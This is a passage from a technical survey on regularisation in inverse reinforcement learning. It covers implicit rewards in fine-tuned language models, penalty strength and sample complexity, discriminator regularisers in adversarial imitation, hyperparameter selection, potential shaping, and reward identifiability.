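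Training on the model's own responses increased variety but made little difference to accuracy in mathematics. In Garg and colleagues' small test, the demonstration missed one state, and the agent benefited from learning how to return from there to states the demonstration covered. A language model cannot delete a wrong token, so it cannot recover in this way. Generating the responses is also slow. For the largest T5 model, one update took 1.36 seconds with IQ-Learn and 1.03 seconds with maximum likelihood, and generating the responses took another 1.82 seconds.

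### Rewards from a fine-tuned model

*Beyond Imitation* starts from the case with no reward penalty. If supervised fine-tuning is a form of IQ-Learn, every fine-tuned model contains an implied reward for each token. The log-probability of a token equals its reward plus the change in value from one state to the next, and these changes cancel over a whole response. An agent can therefore use the log-probabilities as rewards without estimating the values.

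These rewards have a length problem of the same kind as the robots' early falls. A log-probability is never positive, so a response of 10 tokens at −0.5 each gets −5 and one of 20 tokens gets −10. The shorter response wins for no good reason. *Beyond Imitation* removes this bias by subtracting the log-probability from a checkpoint halfway through fine-tuning:

r(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

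A token gets a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely. One example changes a correct calculation of overtime pay to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most of the surrounding tokens kept their earlier rewards.

The method then trains the fine-tuned model further on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts. In tests on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this further training consistently improved on the fine-tuned model on instruction-following benchmarks and matched or exceeded other methods that learn from demonstrations. However, the paper's guarantee that the reward is accurate does not cover the reward used in the experiments, because the guarantee requires a strongly convex reward penalty, while the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without a penalty.

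Roboticists use almost the same construction. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) fine-tunes large robot-control models with a reward based on the log-probability of an action under the cloned policy relative to a uniform policy. This reward encourages the robot to stay close to the demonstrations and to return to them after a mistake. Unlike a language model, a robot can often make that return.

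### Bounded rewards for self-play

In self-play fine-tuning, a language model learns to distinguish example responses from those written by its previous version. The best known method, SPIN, scores a response by how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old model is. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SPIN corresponds to a hard limit on the reward, but the algorithm never enforces that limit, so the score is unbounded.

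The missing limit matters when the model's response is as good as the example, or better. The comparison is then misleading, and an unlimited reward can fit it ever more closely. Li and colleagues replace SPIN's implicit limit with the equal-mixture penalty from *LS-IQ*. They treat a whole response as a single action, so the one-step formula applies. The best reward for a response is zero if the model and the expert are equally likely to write it, and −0.8/c if the model is nine times as likely. A penalty on expert data alone would give −4/c in the second case.

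Their algorithm consistently outperformed existing self-play methods across several families of language models. They also show that SPPO and INPO, two methods that learn from preferences between responses, fit the same framework with the same penalty.

### Learning to reason from examples

Many current methods train models to reason by checking their final answers, but some tasks have no automatic check. IRL can supply a reward for these tasks. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's, while the model learns to produce answers that the critic cannot distinguish from the expert's. GAIL uses the same adversarial game, but here the critic also reasons before it classifies an answer.

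*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares inverse reinforcement learning directly with fine-tuning. It varies how often the learned reward applies, which is another way to limit a reward's complexity. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each model answered correctly on the first attempt. The final column is for a model trained with a reward for correct final answers, which is unavailable to the other methods.

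| Benchmark and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse learned reward | Learned reward at intervals | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
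| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 71.8 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the sparse reward scored 14 to 16 points higher than fine-tuning and came within 4 points of training on checked answers. On the other two benchmarks, which cover general knowledge and medicine, most differences from fine-tuning were about as large as the margins of error, and Llama did worse with a learned reward. The sparse reward beat the more frequent one in seven of the nine rows. This may be because a reward applied in fewer places has fewer ways to fit accidental features of the examples, or the frequent reward may just be harder to train.

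All these methods assume that the demonstrations are good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tests the case where they are not. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned a reward from several imperfect demonstrators who solved arithmetic problems with a chain of one to five calculator calls. The learned reward was then used to rank a perfect solution against one with at most a single error. Maximum entropy IRL, fitted to the pooled demonstrations, ranked the perfect solution higher only 32% of the time, while a constant reward would score 50%. A penalty that only scaled this reward down would not have helped, because scaling does not change the order of the solutions.

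## How strong the penalty should be

The one-step task with ten demonstrations shows the effects of a penalty that is too weak or too strong. Suppose the true expert chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, while the sample contains eight As, two Bs and no C. The highest expected log-likelihood any reward can achieve on the true expert's choices is −0.674. With β = 1 and the penalty (λ/2) Σ r², the reward learned from the sample fits the true expert as follows.

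| λ | Learned probability of C | Fit to the true expert | Shortfall from −0.674 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.766 | 0.092 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | −0.690 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | −0.691 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.251 | −0.900 | 0.226 |

The weakest penalty lets the reward fit the absence of C from the sample, which happened by chance. The strongest penalty makes the rewards so similar that the learner picks C a quarter of the time.

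### Bias and estimation error

Let G(r) be the fit of a reward to the expert's true behaviour, including the entropy term, and Ĝ(r) its fit to the demonstrations. Three rewards matter: r*, which maximises G; r_λ, which maximises G − λψ; and r̂_λ, which maximises Ĝ − λψ and is the only one a learner can compute. The shortfall of the learned reward splits into two parts:

G(r*) − G(r̂_λ) = [G(r*) − G(r_λ)] + [G(r_λ) − G(r̂_λ)].

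The first bracket is the bias, the loss of fit that the penalty would cause even with unlimited data. It is zero at λ = 0 and never falls as λ rises. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. The two can partly cancel in a single sample. At λ = 0.1 in the table, the bias is 0.036 and the estimation error is −0.019. They have opposite signs because the penalty raises the probability of C while the missing C lowers it.

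Averaged over many samples, the trade-off is easier to see. Take a choice between A and B, and let θ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The true value is θ* = 1, so the expert chooses A 73% of the time. Near its maximum the fit is roughly a parabola with curvature h = 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197. Sampling n demonstrations tilts the parabola by a random slope with variance h/n. With the penalty (λ/2)θ², the average shortfall is then approximately

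(h/2) × [ λ²θ*² + h/n ] / (h + λ)².

The term with λ²θ*² is the bias and the term with h/n is the estimation error.

| λ | Bias | Estimation error, n = 10 | Total, n = 10 | Total, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0453 | 0.0455 | 0.0048 |
| 0.1 | 0.0112 | 0.0220 | 0.0331 | 0.0134 |
| 1 | 0.0687 | 0.0014 | 0.0700 | 0.0688 |

The total is smallest at λ = 1/(nθ*²), which is 0.1 for ten demonstrations and 0.01 for a hundred. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation |θ*| would give the same strength. A penalty that removes a third of the error at n = 10 more than doubles the error at n = 100, so the penalty should be weaker when there are more demonstrations. However, the formula can't be used directly because θ* is unknown.

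Other limits on complexity involve the same two errors. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) writes the cost as a weighted sum of basis functions and caps the sum of the absolute weights at θ. A larger cap lets the weighted sum come closer to the true cost. But the method checks the expert's optimality only at sampled state-action pairs, and the number of samples required by the proof grows roughly as θ to the power of the combined dimension of states and actions. With four dimensions in total, doubling the cap multiplies that number by about 16.

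A learner can also simplify the problem by planning less far ahead than the expert. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) bounds the loss from learning with a discount factor γ̂ below the true γ₀. The estimation error in this bound is proportional to 2/(1 − γ̂)² and to the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂. If γ₀ = 0.9, lowering γ̂ from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the first factor from 200 to 50 but adds a bias of up to five times the maximum reward per step. An intermediate γ̂ can therefore do best when there is little data, and experiments on four tasks agreed with this analysis.

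### Faster rates from curvature

An average over n demonstrations typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The shape of the objective determines whether the error in the learned reward is of that order or much smaller. If the objective is flat near its maximum, a small tilt can move the solution to the far end of the permitted range, and the loss is proportional to the tilt. If the objective has curvature h, a tilt of z moves the solution by only z/h, and the loss is z²/(2h), which is of order 1/n because z is of order 1/√n.

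Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 demonstrations at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one. The curvature can come from a squared reward penalty or from the entropy term, which turns the maximum over policies into a smooth, curved function of the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the entropy term can be enough. They consider rewards that are weighted sums of d features and limit the length of the weight vector, but add no squared penalty. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem shrank as 1/√n and grew with the square of the episode length. Theirs has the form

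D_KL(π_E, π̂) ≤ C × [ D_KL(π_E, π_⋆) + d_⋆ log(1/δ) / (βn) ],

plus a term of order 1/n². Here π̂ is the learned policy, π_⋆ is the soft-optimal policy for the best reward in the class, δ is the permitted probability of failure and C is a constant. The effective dimension d_⋆ compares the variability of the expert's features with the curvature of the objective. If transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert, d_⋆ equals βd, and classical theory predicts an average divergence of about d/(2n). For one weight and ten demonstrations this is 0.05, the figure in the first row of the table above.

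The proof follows the argument about tilts. Because the reward is linear in its weights, replacing the expert's true feature totals with sample averages only tilts the objective. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the curvature changes slowly around the best weights, so the parabola is a good approximation there once n is large enough. They also prove a lower bound showing that, in the deterministic case just described, no method can estimate the weights at a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

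The guarantee requires positive curvature in every direction, so different weights must produce different behaviour. Very large rewards leave little curvature. In the choice between A and B, raising the difference in reward from 1 to 10 reduces h from 0.197 to about 0.00005, so the guarantee needs far more demonstrations. The weights also still need a limit, because without one the reward of an action missing from the sample would again fall towards minus infinity.

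### Penalising the reward and the policy together

Zhou and colleagues prove a fast rate for much broader classes of rewards and for a learner that does not know the transition probabilities. They penalise both players in the game between reward and policy. The reward penalty over an episode of H steps is

(λ/2) Σ_h ( ω E_E[r_h²] + (1 − ω) E_π[r_h²] ),

where ω, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the expert's data and the learner's. An equal split corresponds to the penalty in *LS-IQ*. On the policy side, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy replaces the entropy term. If the reference chooses uniformly at random, this is the entropy term again, apart from a constant. The reference can also be a cloned policy.

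Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate action values for the current reward from all past episodes, with a bonus for state-action pairs that the learner knows little about.
2. Compute the policy that best balances those values against divergence from the reference.
3. Run the policy for one episode.
4. Adjust the reward towards one that better separates the expert from the learner, at a cost for changing it on pairs already in the data.

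After K practice episodes with N demonstrations, the error is at most of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error is the saddle-point gap of the penalised game, which is the most the reward player could gain by changing only the reward, plus the most the policy player could gain by changing only the policy.

The reward penalty produces the 1/N term by cancelling sampling noise. Suppose the current reward and a rival differ by D on the data, measured as a root-mean-square difference. Sampling noise can distort the comparison between them by about aD/√N for some constant a. The squared penalty contributes −bD², where b is proportional to λ. Together these are at most

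aD/√N − bD² ≤ a²/(4bN).

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and N = 100, the distortion is at most 0.01. Without the penalty, it could reach 0.1 for a difference of D = 1. The algorithm uses the same demonstrations in every round, so the current reward depends on the noise in them. The proof therefore bounds the noise for all pairs of rewards at once. For the policy, the divergence penalty makes the loss proportional to the square of the errors in the value estimates, which gives the 1/K term.

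The rate holds for fixed penalty strengths, but its constants grow as the penalties weaken. They include the factors (1 + λω)²/(λω) and 1/β. With ω = 1/2, the first factor equals 4 at λ = 2, about 12 at λ = 0.2 and about 102 at λ = 0.02. The number of practice episodes also grows with the fifth power of the episode length, so doubling the length can require 32 times as many episodes. The analysis assumes that the learner's value functions can represent every target they have to fit, which is hard to check for a neural network.

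Someone who wants to imitate cares about the ordinary difference in return, without penalties. If the penalised gap is ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the definitions give, for every reward in the class,

J(r, π_E) − J(r, π) ≤ ε + λH/2 + β D_E,

where D_E is the expert's total divergence from the reference policy. More data reduces ε but not the other two terms. To bring the whole bound down in proportion to ε, the learner has to shrink λ and β in proportion to ε as well. The factor 1/λ then raises the required number of demonstrations from order 1/ε to order 1/ε², which is the slower rate again. A reference policy close to the expert reduces D_E, but the term with λ remains.

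Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the fast rate does not carry over directly to unpenalised imitation. For experts who randomise, a known lower bound of order 1/ε² applies to general policy classes. The table compares the two fast rates with earlier results listed by Zhou and colleagues, leaving out constants and the effects of episode length and complexity.

| Method and setting | What ε measures | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
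|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | difference in return | 1/ε | none |
| Cloning, expert may randomise | difference in return | 1/ε² | none |
| Adversarial imitation, finite tables, deterministic expert | difference in return | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Adversarial imitation, general function classes | difference in return | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, linear rewards | divergence between trajectories | 1/ε | none, as the environment is known |
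| Zhou and colleagues, general function classes | penalised saddle-point gap | 1/ε | 1/ε |

Values in the third column can be compared only between rows that use the same measure of error. For example, a divergence of 0.01 allows the probability of an event to differ by up to about 0.07, because the difference can grow with the square root of the divergence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rate therefore does not guarantee that the difference in return falls equally fast under every possible reward.

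### Seven ways to regularise a discriminator

Most adversarial imitation methods regularise the discriminator, the classifier network that supplies the reward, rather than penalising the size of the reward directly. The discriminator's raw output, the logit, is zero when the network assigns equal probability to a state-action pair coming from the expert or the learner. In GAIL, a higher logit gives a higher reward. The largest comparison of these regularisers, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), covers seven.

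| Scheme | What happens during training | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | the loss includes λ(slope − k)², at random points between expert and learner data | how fast the logit changes with the input |
| Spectral normalisation | the network divides each layer's weight matrix by the most that the matrix can stretch an input | how fast the output can change anywhere |
| Mixup | the classifier trains on blends of expert and learner data, with labels blended in the same proportion | abrupt changes between the two datasets |
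| Dropout | the network ignores a random selection of inputs and hidden units at each step | reliance on any one input or unit |
| Weight decay | each update shrinks the network's parameters | the size of the parameters |
| Entropy bonus | the loss is lower when the output is close to 50% | confident classifications |
| Positive-unlabelled loss (PUGAIL) | the loss treats a fixed share of the learner's data as being as good as the expert's | the penalty on good behaviour by the learner |

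Limiting a reward's slope is different from limiting its size. Suppose two states are one unit apart. Rewards of 5 and 5 have a sum of squares of 50 and a slope of 0, while rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 have a sum of squares of 0.5 and a slope of 1. A squared penalty favours the second pair, and a gradient penalty with a target slope of k = 0 favours the first. The entropy bonus comes closest to penalising size, because a confident classification requires a large logit (4.6 for 99% confidence, 0.4 for 60%). Zhou and colleagues note that a squared penalty doesn't necessarily make the reward smooth in its inputs, so their theory doesn't explain why gradient penalties or spectral normalisation work.

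### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five were simulated walking and running tasks, with demonstrations from a trained agent. In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from a person. Each learner received 11 trajectories, with only every twentieth state-action pair kept.

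The experiment randomly varied dozens of settings at once, including the learning algorithm. The main score for each regulariser was the 95th percentile of performance across all other settings, which is roughly what someone could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. Varying the settings guards against a common error, in which a method looks better only because the fixed settings happen to suit it.

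Spectral normalisation did best overall, with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay close behind and about equal. Orsini and colleagues had not seen dropout or weight decay in earlier work on adversarial imitation. On the four easiest tasks, regularisers gave at most a minor improvement. Regularisation mattered on the humanoid and hand tasks, and more with human demonstrations than with artificial ones, probably because a discriminator can overfit more easily to a person's habits, such as pausing before an action. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, PUGAIL did better than spectral normalisation.

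The best strengths were sometimes far from the usual ones. Weight decay worked best with a coefficient of 10, much larger than in ordinary supervised learning. Dropout worked best when it removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. A strength of 1 was best overall for the gradient penalty.

The discriminator's learning rate acted as an implicit regulariser. With no explicit regulariser, with PUGAIL, or with the entropy bonus, performance improved markedly when the rate was as low as 0.000001, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. The other schemes were not very sensitive to the rate. A discriminator that learns slowly has less opportunity to fit chance patterns in the data, so a regulariser may appear to help partly because it makes careful tuning unnecessary. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results with no explicit regulariser on the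 same walking tasks that an earlier study had used to conclude that certain algorithms need a gradient penalty. The earlier study had tested only one configuration.

The scores measure how well the policies performed, not whether the learned rewards were correct. Only two of the ten tasks used human demonstrations.

### Later comparisons

Later results do not confirm a general ranking. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) compared five options on MinAtar, a set of miniature video games, with strengths taken from Orsini and colleagues. They tested GAIL and their own variant, DAIL, which differ in how they convert the discriminator's logit into a reward. GAIL's reward has no upper limit, while DAIL's stays between 0 and 1. DAIL's conversion was discovered by a search guided by a language model. In the table, a random policy scores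 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Regulariser | GAIL, Asterix | GAIL, Breakout | GAIL, Space Invaders | GAIL, average | DAIL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

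On these games, GAIL had its best average score with no regulariser and by far its worst with spectral normalisation, the best scheme on the robot tasks. Spectral normalisation did not lower the average score of DAIL, whose reward is bounded. Effects varied widely between games, and the gradient penalty more than halved GAIL's score on Asterix but raised it on the other two. The regularisation strengths came from the robot tasks, so the experiment tests how well those settings transfer, and different strengths might have changed the order.

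*DecompGAIL* (2025) reports that gradient penalties modestly improved a weak baseline for traffic simulation but made a better method less realistic overall. One reason smoothness can hurt is that a few centimetres can determine whether a car collides or leaves the road, and a discriminator with a limited slope has trouble telling the two sides of such a boundary apart.

The more recent evidence from controlling simulated and real robots still favours regularisation. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), training was unstable without a gradient penalty, and a strength of 10 worked best, ten times the best overall value in Orsini and colleagues' experiments. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation seemed to stabilise training. Its simulations used no weight penalty,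 but one appeared to help in the real-robot experiment. These last observations are informal and were not tested for statistical significance.

### Choosing λ without the true reward

Much of this research selects settings by measuring performance under the true reward, which real users of IRL do not know. Some papers fix a value. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, sets λ to 0.5 in a linear programme and then compares results for larger and smaller values.

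The strength of the penalty matters more when there are few demonstrations. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 in a method that uses demonstrations from related tasks as a prior. With few trajectories, 0.1 had the highest average score and varied least between runs. The weakest and strongest penalties both gave erratic results, the strongest possibly because it made the learner depend too much on which trajectories it had seen in the other tasks. After only 20 trajectories, all three strengths gave close to optimal results.

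Cross-validation is the standard statistical method for choosing λ. The learner sets some demonstrations aside, learns a reward from the rest at several values of λ, and keeps the value whose soft-optimal policy gives the held-out actions the highest probability. Xu and colleagues choose their discount factor this way, and the same procedure works for λ. But demonstrations are scarce, so the held-out set can easily miss a rare action. If the expert chooses C 5% of the time, five held-out choices contain no C with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. A test set without C favours a policy that avoids C, and so a penalty that is too weak. Averaging over repeated splits helps, but not if the action is missing from all the data. The best λ also falls roughly as 1/n, so a value chosen with 80% of the demonstrations should shrink by about a fifth when the learner trains on all of them.

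Matching error compares the behaviour of the trained policy with the demonstrations. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) tested several such measures with more than 10,000 agents, three imitation algorithms and nine simulated robot tasks. They repeatedly drew 25 configurations at random, picked the best by each measure, and checked its score under the true reward.

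The most reliable measure was the Wasserstein distance between the states that the learner and the expert visited. Using this distance to choose both the algorithm and its settings gave average scores similar to the expert's. The error in predicting the expert's actions was less reliable because it ignores where those actions lead. The return under the learned reward was usually worse still. An adversarial reward changes throughout training, and its scale depends on the settings, so a higher return in one run does not necessarily mean better behaviour. For the same reason, this return cannot be used to choose λ, because λ directly changes the size of the reward.

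Hussenot and colleagues got similar results whether they measured the distance to the training demonstrations or to held-out ones. This is surprising given the risk of overfitting. In the ten-demonstration example, the policy closest to the training data is always the one with the weakest penalty, so matching error on those data would lead to choosing λ = 0. The poor configurations in their experiments probably failed to imitate at all, which would be clear from either dataset. They also had only five held-out trajectories per task, and all the demonstrations came from trained agents. The distance requires a sensible scale for each part of the state, so it has the same problem with units as a penalty on weights.

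Copying λ from a similar task with a known reward avoids these measurements. Hussenot and colleagues expected its success to depend heavily on how similar the tasks are. For example, spectral normalisation for GAIL performed poorly on MinAtar with settings taken from robot tasks.

Two other approaches need no held-out data. For a linear programme with an absolute-value penalty, the learner can compute the critical λ at which the reward vanishes and stay below it. This value is an upper limit on useful strengths, but it doesn't account for sampling error or show which smaller value predicts the expert best. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a way to choose between whole classes of reward functions, such as sums of few or many features. The method adds a class's estimated misfit to a bound on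 its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can fit random noise. The misfit is the gradient of the expert's return with respect to its policy, which would be zero if no small change could improve that policy. If the bound greatly overestimates the risk of overfitting, the method selects a class that is too simple.

Held-out likelihood and matching error also cannot distinguish between two rewards that produce the same policy in the demonstration environment, because both evaluate only the policy. More demonstrations from that environment will not remove this limitation.

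## Is the simpler reward the right one?

When several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, a penalised method still returns only one of them. Anyone who treats that reward as the expert's real motive, or reuses it elsewhere, relies on three premises:

1. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations.
2. Among the rewards that fit, a simpler one is more likely to be true, or at least to work in a new environment.
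3. The penalty measures simplicity in the sense that matters.

If all three hold, the penalised reward is the best available guess. Nobody in this literature disputes that many rewards fit the demonstrations, but how those rewards differ still matters because the penalty has to be used to choose among them.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is the standard way to construct rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward with

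r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and gives up the potential of each state it leaves. Along a trajectory, every potential except the first cancels. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, from the return of every policy. The fit term stays the same because the expert's return and the best attainable return shift by the same amount.

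*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) credits Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell with showing that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved in 1999 that no other added term does so for all transition probabilities. Jeon and colleagues show that shaping also preserves the optimal policy under other policy regularisers.

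The table shows the effect of shaping on the two-state task, where moving right gives a reward of −1 and each step spent staying on the right gives 2. All five rewards have the same optimal policy, and the same soft-optimal policy for any β. The last column is for the icy version of the task, in which moving right fails 95 times in 100. It gives the return, under the original reward, of an agent that starts on the left and plans with that row's reward.

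| Reward | Left, stay | Left, move | Right, stay | Right, move | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Return on ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| leaving the right costs, the trip there is free | 0 | 0 | 1.89 | −1.11 | 3 | 4.80 | −0.69 |
| staying put pays, more so on the right | 0.53 | 0 | 2.47 | 0 | 3 | 6.40 | −0.69 |
| smallest sum of squares | −0.22 | −0.70 | 1.72 | −0.80 | 3.44 | 4.14 | −0.69 |
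| the trip right pays, the trip back costs | 0 | 8 | 1 | −10 | 19 | 165 | −9.57 |

An absolute-value penalty does not distinguish between the first three rewards, because they all have a sum of 3, and no shaped version of the reward has a lower sum. A very weak squared penalty selects the fourth. Only an agent with the original reward stays off the ice. An agent with the last reward struggles across the ice, goes straight back, and starts again, because it collects 8 for every attempt.

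Both penalties usefully rule out the last reward, but the choice between the original reward and the fourth is a convention.

When two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. With an independent Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on each of the four entries, the fourth reward has about 1.5 times the probability density of the original. More demonstrations do not change this ratio.

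### What a soft-optimal expert reveals

If the expert is soft-optimal, potential shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that an observer knows the expert's policy π exactly, along with the transition probabilities, γ and β. For any choice of a value v(s) for each state, they prove that exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with those values:

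r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

This is the inverse Bellman operator from IQ-Learn, applied to Q(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s). Any v is consistent, because the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1 over actions, so the smoothed maximum of Q(s, a) over actions is v(s).

Changing v is the same as shaping with a potential, so any two rewards that fit the behaviour differ only by shaping. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n entries free. In the two-state task, the behaviour fixes two of the four numbers. Without the entropy term, the observer learns only which action is best in each state, so far more rewards fit the behaviour.

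A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can remove most of this freedom. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert leaves the left state with probability 0.82 at each step under either of the first two rewards in the table. If γ is 0.5 instead, the probability is 0.56 under the original reward and 0.68 under the second. An expert who cares less about the future gives more weight to any immediate penalty for the trip, so its behaviour shows whether the reward includes such a penalty.

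Policies from two environments with different transition probabilities can also determine the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues show that they do so if shaping with one potential in the first environment can change the reward exactly as shaping with another does in the second only when at least one of the two potentials is constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) builds on this result with a version that reduces to checking the rank of a matrix made from the two sets of transition probabilities.

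A deadline can sometimes replace the second expert. At the last step, the expert has no future rewards to consider, so its choices show how the actions' immediate rewards differ within each state. Its earlier choices then show how much the states are worth. In the two-state task, two steps are enough. Recovering the reward this way requires a reward that does not change over time, a known reward for the final state, and the expert's action probabilities at every step.

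### A reward that is unique by construction

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose one reward from the set by a fixed rule. They first fit a policy to the demonstrations by penalised maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. They take β times the log of the policy's action probabilities as a provisional reward, then add the shaping term that minimises the average squared reward. The average weights each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it in the long run.

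The answer is unique because the squared size is strictly convex and only the zero potential leaves the reward unchanged. This is because, in the weighted measure, the shaping term is always at least 1 − γ times as large as the potential that produces it. With unlimited data, a squared penalty with the same weights also leads to this reward as λ falls towards zero.

Unique does not mean true. In the two-state task with β = 1, the expert spends about 98% of its time staying on the right, so the rule works hardest to shrink that entry:

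| | Left, stay | Left, move | Right, stay | Right, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Least-squares reward, weighted by the expert's visits | −1.88 | −2.26 | 0.06 | −2.56 |
| Least-squares reward, equal weights | −0.22 | −0.70 | 1.72 | −0.80 |

Each rule has exactly one answer, and the answers differ. An agent that plans with either least-squares reward sets out across the ice.

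Belomestny and colleagues state that their least-squares reward is only a canonical representative of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Their error bounds measure the distance to that representative. For two-dimensional states and action values that are smooth to second order, the squared error falls roughly as N^(−2/3), where N is the number of recorded steps. A larger N therefore brings the estimate closer to the least-squares reward, which may be far from the expert's reward.

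Choosing the simpler reward is useful for comparing animals or patients, since two people who analyse the same behaviour will get the same reward. But it gives no reason to expect that reward to hold up in a new environment.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The best-known evidence that a simpler reward transfers better comes from Fu and colleagues. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), resembles GAIL but aims to produce a reward that people can reuse. Its classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

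D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s), so f acts as the reward and −log π as the entropy bonus. If f could be any function of the state and action, it would become log π_E, the reward that links IRL to cloning. Splitting f into a reward term g and a shaping term built from h lets h capture the shaping, so that g doesn't have to. In deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant and h recovers the value function.

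The first of three transfer tests used random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. A learned reward g that depended only on the state recovered the true reward and produced optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. When g could also depend on the action, the resulting policy did little better than acting at random. The second test moved a wall in a maze after training, and the agent consistently found the new route to the goal only with the state-only g.

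For the third test, they trained on a four-legged robot and then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Averaged over five runs, an agent that optimised the learned state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one that optimised the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59. The learned reward was therefore good enough for an agent to learn a new gait, but that agent scored only 41% as much as the one trained on the true reward.

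Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the simulated HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. Cao and colleagues found that the condition Fu and colleagues placed on the environment was not precise enough. If there is only one action, for example, every transition may be possible, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. The corrected condition from Cao and colleagues requires either deterministic transitions or enough actions with independent effects to cover the possible next states.

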